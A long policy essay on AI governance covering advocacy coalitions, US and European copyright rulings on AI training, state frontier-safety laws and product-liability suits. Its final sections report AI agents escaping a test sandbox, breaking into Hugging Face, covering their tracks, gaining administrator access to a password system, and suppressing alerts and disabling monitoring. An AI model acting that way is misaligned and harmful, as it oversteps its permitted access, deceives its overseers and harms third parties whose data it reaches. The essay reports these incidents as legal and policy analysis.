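The best argument for a broad coalition is that the access and advertising companies buy work well on technical questions that voters ignore, and much less well on questions that decide elections. If the public will not mobilize over extinction, the pressure has to come from concerns people already have. The LessWrong essay's example is Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death, after she had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act. That law gave a regulator broad powers over platforms, well beyond the original complaint. A campaign about children and chatbots might similarly lead to testing, incident reports and independent oversight that cover dangerous models too. By the essay's own account, this overlap is its least proven claim.

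Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate campaigners can work in many different ways because they share one goal, slowing and reversing global warming. Opponents of AI have no such shared goal. A screenwriter may want to be paid for training data, while a safety researcher may want some models never to be built. In Britain, the think tank IPPR nevertheless sees an anti-AI coalition forming around extreme risks, copyright and children's safety.

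Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, makes the best argument against a mass movement for AI safety. Such a movement needs a simple demand that it can repeat for years, but useful safety policy changes as the technology does. In Leicht's view, a movement built around a training threshold of 10^25 operations would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. It also couldn't tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk. Members would drift toward causes with clearer results, such as inequality or the environment, and politicians could satisfy them with laws that do nothing about dangerous models.

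Leicht also worries about appearances. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety funders had organized it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. The worst behavior of a movement's members would also hurt respectable groups. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist. Rogers thinks disruptive protest can also help moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was very unpopular, but its protests drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

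The objection about shifting demands is weaker than it looks. The AI Act uses the threshold Leicht mentions, but the Commission can depart from it. A movement could demand a regulator with that discretion, which is simple enough for a placard, and let the regulator's staff set the numbers. The objection about drift is harder to answer, because the public is most willing to act on environmental harm, and a law on data centers' water use would reveal nothing about what the models inside them can do.

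The two sides disagree less about artists and workers than the dispute suggests. Leicht favors organizations that each represent one group on one issue, such as artists on copyright, and work with safety advocates on particular bills. The defense of the AI Act's binding rules in 2023 worked roughly this way, as did SAG-AFTRA's support for a California safety bill the following year. Such an alliance is less likely to be taken over by another cause, but only its safety advocates would be there to get dangerous models tested.

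## From 2023: what courts decided about training on copyrighted works

The screenwriters' 2023 contract left open whether studios could train AI on members' scripts. Since 2023, other rightsholders, including authors, newspapers, music publishers and film studios, have sued most of the large AI developers for training models on their work without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November 2026 that American courts had not settled whether such training is legal. The three most important rulings depended heavily on where the company got its copies, what it built with them, and what evidence the copyright owners brought.

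### The copies an AI company makes

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to make copies, so a judge first has to work out which copies the company made. Judge William Alsup did this for Anthropic's Claude models in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the main ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic. A book goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company downloads the book, or buys and scans it, and stores the file in a library.
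2. Engineers choose books for a particular model and copy them into a training set.
3. Software strips out page numbers, headers and repeated text, which makes another copy.
4. Software turns the cleaned text into tokens, numbers that stand for short strings of characters. Training copies this version repeatedly while the model learns which tokens tend to go together.
5. The finished model may retain some of the text. The authors argued that Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost word for word, and Alsup assumed for the purpose of the ruling that they were right.
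6. A user may get the model to reproduce a passage, which is one more copy.

Anthropic admitted that it had copied each book so many times that even estimating the number would be impractical. A copyright owner can challenge any of these copies separately, so a company may have a good defense for the copies it made in training but none for the one in its library.

### Fair use and its four factors

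The usual defense is fair use, which the company has to prove. Judge Vince Chhabria set out the test in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the ruling in Kadrey v. Meta. The Copyright Act lists four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges mainly ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.
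2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than lists of facts.
3. How much of the work the company used.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than counting how many favor each side. At a June 2026 hearing in the case against Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, the appeal judges said that purpose and market effect matter more than the nature of the work and the amount copied, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*.

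### Why registration decides who can claim

An author has copyright from the moment of writing, but the owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing. To claim statutory damages, the owner must normally have registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. These damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. An owner who registered too late must prove an actual loss or show that some of the infringer's profits came from the infringement. For one novel in a training set of millions, the provable loss may be no more than the price of a copy.

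The registration requirement therefore excludes many of the people whose work the companies used. The class that Alsup certified in July 2025 covered only books with a standard identification number and a timely registration. Anthropic had pirated more than seven million copies, but fewer than 500,000 works qualified. Duplicates explain some of the difference. Large publishers register their books routinely, while self-published and foreign authors often don't.

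Owners who did register can seek very large sums. Music publishers are seeking $3 billion from Anthropic in a case about more than 20,000 songs, roughly the maximum of $150,000 per song. In Shavell's model, companies take too little care when they expect to pay less than the harm they cause. Statutory damages can instead lead them to take too much care, because a company may owe far more than the owner lost.

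### Bartz: lawful training and an unlawful library

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company could have bought books, but in 2021 and 2022 it downloaded pirated copies to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 it instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often used ones. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

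Judge Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the ones it had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarizes his reasoning on each fair use factor. He considered training highly transformative and compared the model to a person who reads many books to become a writer. The books' expressive nature counted against Anthropic, but he found it reasonable to copy them whole because training needs a lot of good text.

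On market effect, the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Anthropic used software to filter its output. Alsup declined to count competition from new works that people might write with Claude, or license fees the authors might have earned. He found that all four fair-use factors weighed against the pirated library.

Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The authors got this money because of how the company had acquired the books, and the ruling gave them no right to payment for training. If other judges follow Alsup, a company could buy a used novel for $10, scan it and train on it, and the novelist would earn nothing, since authors get no royalty on second-hand sales.

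### Kadrey: Meta wins, and the judge describes a better case against it

Two days later Chhabria, a judge of the same court, ruled for Meta but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had tried to license books, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights to license books for AI training, and no organization could license them collectively. After escalating the question to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from LibGen, a pirate library.

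The authors lost on market effect. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even with prompts designed to extract memorized text, neither side's expert could get it to produce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks. They also claimed the license fees Meta had not paid as a harm, but Chhabria held that they had no right to a market in training licenses. Counting those fees as a harm would be circular, because a company owes a fee only if its use is not fair.

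Chhabria thought a third theory, market dilution, was much stronger. A model trained on biographies can produce endless new ones. Readers would probably still buy Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but lesser-known lives of Johnson could lose sales to AI-generated biographies that copy none of their sentences. Fewer people would bother to write biographies as a result. The thirteen authors barely raised this theory and brought no evidence for it, so Meta won. The ruling applies only to them, and it did not end their separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other downloaders.

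Alsup and Chhabria disagree about whether this kind of competition counts. Alsup compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person with a model can produce countless works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort.

There are two good objections to market dilution. First, copyright does not protect style, facts or ideas, so a new biography that borrows only those is normally legal competition. Second, no single book makes much difference to a model, so the many new works would have appeared even if Meta had left out any one author's book. On Chhabria's account of the law, one reply to the second objection is that the court should ask what would happen to the market if everyone could copy in this way, a test that counts the books together. The first objection is harder to answer,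 and even a judge who accepts the market dilution theory will want sales figures.

Chhabria also explained that a company that loses on fair use often needs only to buy a license, and would have to stop using the works only if it could not or would not pay. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that losing such cases would stop the technology, given the billions or trillions of dollars that companies expect to earn. If he is right, even a complete victory for authors would make AI more expensive to develop without stopping it.

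### Ross: an "ordinary copyright case"

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross built a rival search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from opinions.

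In the opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves described how Ross trained its program (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the contractor labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The program learned from the labels which passages answer a question well.

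The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions, and found that for 2,243 of them the memo was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The appeals court agreed that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool.

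| | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | The same court, another judge | Federal appeals court in Philadelphia |
| What the company copied | Pirated and purchased books | Pirated books | 2,243 headnotes |
| What it built | A general chatbot | General language models | A search engine that competed with Westlaw |
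| Effect on the market | Competition from new works did not count | Dilution could count, but the authors had no evidence | Direct competition for the same customers |
| Result | Training fair, pirated library not | Training fair as to these thirteen authors | Not fair |

The outcomes of these cases are easier to reconcile than the courts' reasoning. A company that copies a work to take its owner's customers is in a weaker legal position than one that copies works to build a general tool. The Ross ruling binds federal trial courts in only a few eastern states and the US Virgin Islands, and the main cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are elsewhere.

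### How two alliances read the rulings

The Copyright Alliance represents creators and companies that own copyrights. Its *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argued that Alsup had given too little attention to market effect and misread a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, but welcomed the ruling on piracy. The Authors Alliance, which speaks for authors who want wide access to their work, praised Alsup's analysis as "thoughtful and well-reasoned" in its response to the Meta ruling, *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). Authors therefore disagree in these disputes, and a publisher that claims to speak for them may not represent their views.

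The two groups disagreed again over Ross. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took the ruling as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), complained that the court had done fair use a disservice and got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea.

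The complaint about merger has some force, because Westlaw tells its editors to stay close to the court's language, and there are a limited number of accurate ways to state a rule of law. But the trial judge had chosen headnotes whose wording differed from the opinion's, so there was evidently more than one way to state the rule.

Madigan's warning is probably right for only some defendants. The court stressed that Ross's program was not generative, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the court's reasoning on generative AI almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A newspaper whose readers now get the news from a chatbot can argue that it is in Westlaw's position, though a novelist would find that argument harder to make.

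### The news, music and film cases

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers and authors have cases before the same court. The publishers claim 10.8 million works between them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 they were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI cited 20 outside briefs, several of which attack the theory of market dilution. The Justice Department told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The government's view doesn't bind the judge, but the publishers now face opposition from the federal executive as well as two very large companies.

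Unlike Bartz, the music publishers' first case against Anthropic also concerns output. Universal, Concord and ABKCO have asked for a ruling that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that training is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

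At hearings in October, Judge Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but she also called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in the larger case over 20,000 songs, which also names Amodei, but let them amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

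Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, whose image generator can draw characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Midjourney pleads fair use and wants the studios to disclose their internal use of AI, to see whether they too train on unlicensed work. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called that request a fishing expedition. Sizov (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that Singer also said the studios did not want to stop AI or even close Midjourney's business, but only to stop the company copying their films and shows. In August 2026 the studios were also resisting Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

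Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits in the United States that month.

### Courts outside the United States

Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In London, the High Court mostly rejected Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Getty had dropped its main complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics memorized in a model were copies and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover them. A Hungarian court had already referred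 a publisher's case about Google's chatbot to the EU Court of Justice, whose rulings guide courts in every member state. Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, but according to Harfield, opposition to a new proposal there on AI and copyright was growing by November 2026.

### ChatGPT users' conversations as evidence

To prove that ChatGPT reproduces its articles, a newspaper needs to see ChatGPT's outputs to users. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in the New York Times case, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, but not those of enterprise customers. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its promises to users. Wang refused to let individual users join the case to object. The duty to keep new logs lasted until late September.

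In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only conversations involving the publishers' work, and said that more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that reproduce no articles can still be relevant because they help show what people use ChatGPT for, which bears on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. The court considered the removal of names, the sample's limited size and a protective order on the lawyers enough to protect users.

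Those safeguards are real but imperfect, since someone who describes a rare illness and a small town may be recognizable without a name. In 2023 the Italian regulator made OpenAI give people more control over their data, but two years later a property claim in New York took some control away from its users. As parties to the lawsuit, the publishers could demand evidence. Only OpenAI was there to represent its large and scattered group of users, and it had its own reasons to keep the logs from its opponents.

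### What the lawsuits have revealed

American lawsuits have revealed far more about training data than the summaries required by the EU AI Act. Court papers show that Anthropic downloaded a collection of 196,640 pirated books in early 2021, at least five million copies from LibGen that June, and at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. *Order on Class Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes an employee who greeted the last of these with the message "zlibrary my beloved". About two-thirds of the data for the first two generations of Llama came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages.

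Much of what companies disclose in court stays out of public view. Anthropic took back a spreadsheet that showed the mixture of data behind various models, and the parties were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a magistrate judge approved a procedure in September 2026 that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train five generations of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. No European regulator has announced that it obtained a comparable collection, but the studios' lawyers will use this one to look for their clients' films.

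The three rulings contain no findings about whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, because neither side needed any. The closest thing to a safety test was the experts' attempt to extract books from Llama. They tried to get around the model's training, as safety testers do, but only to measure how many words of a novel it would reproduce.

Copyright law may have a small indirect benefit for catastrophic-risk governance. Anthropic's output filters helped its case, which gives companies a reason to control what their models produce, and similar filters can block instructions for making a weapon. Such filters do little when anyone can download a model's weights, because users can run the model without them.

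The ChatGPT logs could be more useful to a safety regulator than anything else in these cases. People probably asked for help with a serious crime in some of the 20 million conversations, and a regulator could see from the answers how well the safeguards worked. But the publishers' lawyers have no reason to study those answers, and the protective order restricts what they can do with them.

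## From 2024: state safety laws and safety lawsuits in the United States

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required the largest developers, before releasing a model, to determine whether it could help someone make a weapon, a question judges in the copyright cases had no reason to consider. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws. Over the same period, bereaved families and state attorneys general have sued AI companies over safety, mostly under laws that long predate chatbots.

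### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Its computation threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Wang traces this focus partly to fear of malicious users, and contrasts it with conventional safety science, which tries to keep risks acceptably low when people use a technology normally.

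A developer's duties would have started before training and continued after release:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent this, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.
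3. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine. For a first violation, the fine could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for a later violation, up to 30 percent.

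Wiener had already made major concessions to get the bill through the legislature. Earlier versions would have created a state agency for frontier models, exposed developers to perjury charges if they lied about their compliance, and allowed fines before any harm or imminent threat. The amendments of August 2024 removed all three provisions, though the attorney general could still ask a judge to order a developer to stop.

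### What the bill's allies wanted

SB 1047 contained no rules on copyright or jobs, but it attracted supporters who cared about both. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which would have helped university researchers and start-ups that could not afford their own.

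The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had less to gain. Its legislative priority that year was limiting digital replicas, and Newsom signed two bills on the subject on September 17. A week later, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda and Mark Ruffalo, urged him to sign SB 1047, although it would not have entitled them to payment for the use of their work or let them veto it.

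This alliance fits Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists poorly, because the people with money at stake in AI did not stand to profit from this rule. They may have hoped that once a state had held AI companies responsible for weapons, it would be more willing to hold them responsible for voices and scripts. A simpler explanation is that the strikes had left performers well organized and distrustful of AI, and they agreed with the bill.

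More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill, whose whistleblower protections would have helped them directly. Elon Musk supported it even though it could have covered xAI's models. After Wiener adopted some of Anthropic's amendments, the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. The best objection was that a developer that published its model's weights would have stayed responsible for versions that other people modified, unless those people spent more than $10 million on the changes. Developers cannot supervise everyone who modifies their models, so some might have stopped publishing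 weights, and academics and small companies would have lost free models to build on. Supporters could reply that, if a model can help kill thousands of people, the developer's inability to control it is a reason not to publish it.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

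The point about small models has some merit, but it probably wasn't decisive. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues, so it covers even fewer developers. The two bills differ far more in what developers must do and what they risk if they don't comply, so the industry's objections to those parts probably mattered more than the scope did. In the meantime, a group of experts Newsom had convened had also given him a report favoring transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

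### Three laws that passed

New York went through a similar process more quickly. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and imposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

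| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| Start | Never, because of the veto | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Those with models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
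| Main document to publish | Safety protocol, with redactions | Safety framework, plus a report on each new model | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the state has already opened registration for the companies the law covers. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation. New York has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

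All three states acted while politicians in Washington were trying to override state AI laws.

### What the states dropped, and who gained

The most important part of SB 1047 that California gave up was the duty to hold back a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. Because the developer writes the framework itself, it can set a very high threshold for danger, release a risky model and still comply.

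SB 53 also has smaller fines. The developer that spent $1 billion on computing would have faced a fine of up to $100 million under SB 1047, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. For any company large enough to be subject to all of SB 53's duties, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

SB 53 still improves on voluntary commitments, and it protects whistleblowers. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in models used only internally. Few laws give a government information about models before their release.

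Smaller developers gained from the revenue threshold. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents to California, but does not need a safety framework. Although revenue reflects fairly well what a company can afford, it is a poor guide to the danger the company creates. A research company that had raised billions of dollars from investors and sold nothing would escape most of the law.

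The largest developers also gained, since most of them already published safety frameworks and the new laws added little to their costs. Auditors will gain in Illinois, where the law guarantees them customers from 2028. They will be a small, organized group with a financial interest in keeping a safety rule in place. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client.

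### Chatbots as defective products

The first safety lawsuits were about harm to children. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

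The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, as 860 AM The Answer reported in *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped their son to take his own life.

The word "product" matters because of strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless. In California, a plaintiff can win by proving that a defective design caused the injury. A design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. A plaintiff can also argue that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Lawyers usually add negligence claims, which require proof of carelessness, in case the strict liability claims fail. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*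 (2026), filed for an adult user, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, and adds a claim under California's consumer protection law.

Companies can argue that a chatbot's words are speech, not a product, or that the user's own decision caused the harm. If plaintiffs overcome those defenses, the precedent could reach beyond chatbots. In the hospital example, the patients' families could argue that a model that helps strangers break into networks is defectively designed, and they would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But the attacker's choice to commit a crime would give the developer a stronger defense than it would have against a child's parents in a chatbot case.

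States soon made similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, with ten counts that include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It seeks up to $10,000 per violation. On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, noted that many of the accusations resembled those the states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. The attorneys general were reusing a method that had worked, and juries can understand harm to a child much more easily than the danger of an ability that nobody has used yet.

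### Changes that came before any verdict

OpenAI started changing ChatGPT within weeks of the Raine suit. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company was working urgently on the safety of young users, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). This is some evidence that a lawsuit can protect later users, even if it comes too late for the person already harmed.

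Bonta also had leverage over OpenAI because it began as a charity and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block its restructuring plan. The two attorneys general wrote to the company about the deaths of young users and reminded it that its founding documents made safety a goal. In October 2025 Bonta announced concessions that would protect OpenAI's charitable assets and ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that a safety committee on the company's board could halt a release. Charity law thus produced a power close to the one Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, but the company's own directors hold it, and this approach works only on a developer that used to be a charity.

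A company may not be around to pay for the harm it did. Character.AI planned to auction its platform on December 1, 2026, along with the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. California Attorney General Bonta and other members of a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the sale had no safeguards for those users, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A buyer of a company's assets generally does not take on its legal liabilities, so a family that sues later may find that the seller has no money and the buyer owes nothing. In planning the sale, the company also treated as property the conversations that families describe as evidence of a dangerous product.

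### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

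SB 53 was already in force, but its reporting rule fits this event badly. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) summarizes a BBC report that the agents tried to cover their tracks, so a lawyer could argue that this clause applied. The legislators described the catastrophe they feared in detail but said much less about near misses.

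Other attorneys general also reacted to the break-in, including Pennsylvania's, who joined a coalition demanding information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued on November 16.

### What California claims

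California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on ending public nuisances, but no AI statute.

| Claim | What California has to prove | What it wants |
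|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | That OpenAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. For fraud, it is enough that the public was likely to be deceived | An order to stop, $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of profits |
| Public nuisance | That OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An order to remove the danger |

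The case therefore rests on consumer protection and nuisance law, though the state's safety law, SB 53, could still be relevant. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law, so a breach of SB 53 could support that claim. Safety frameworks may also help prove deception, because requiring a company to publish more about its precautions gives prosecutors more statements to compare with its conduct.

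The deception claim is the most straightforward. OpenAI told the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, failed to follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents, in which agents took data from Australian government websites and, in one case, gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords.

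Bonta's lawyers also reject the popular description of the AI as "rogue", saying that it evokes science fiction. They argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In Deborah Stone's terms, they have turned a story about a machine with a will of its own into one about a careless company. Critics of the 2023 pause letter had feared that stories about machines acting on their own would shield companies, but here a prosecutor accepts that the machines escaped and still blames the company.

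This may also explain why the state chose not to base its case on computer intrusion. California's computer crime law applies to someone who knowingly enters a system without permission, and OpenAI can say that no person there knew of the attack until it was over. A legal nonprofit has still sued the company under that law, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

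### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California appeared to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, isolated its tests more strictly, restricted internet access and added monitoring. It says most of the incidents were minor.

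The point about other labs could help either side. If every lab's models behave this way, OpenAI almost certainly foresaw it. But a judge may hesitate to call its conduct unreasonable when no competitor has done better.

The improvements since July matter more to the nuisance claim, because a court will be reluctant to order a company to remove a danger it has already removed. Bonta argues that the danger continues. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

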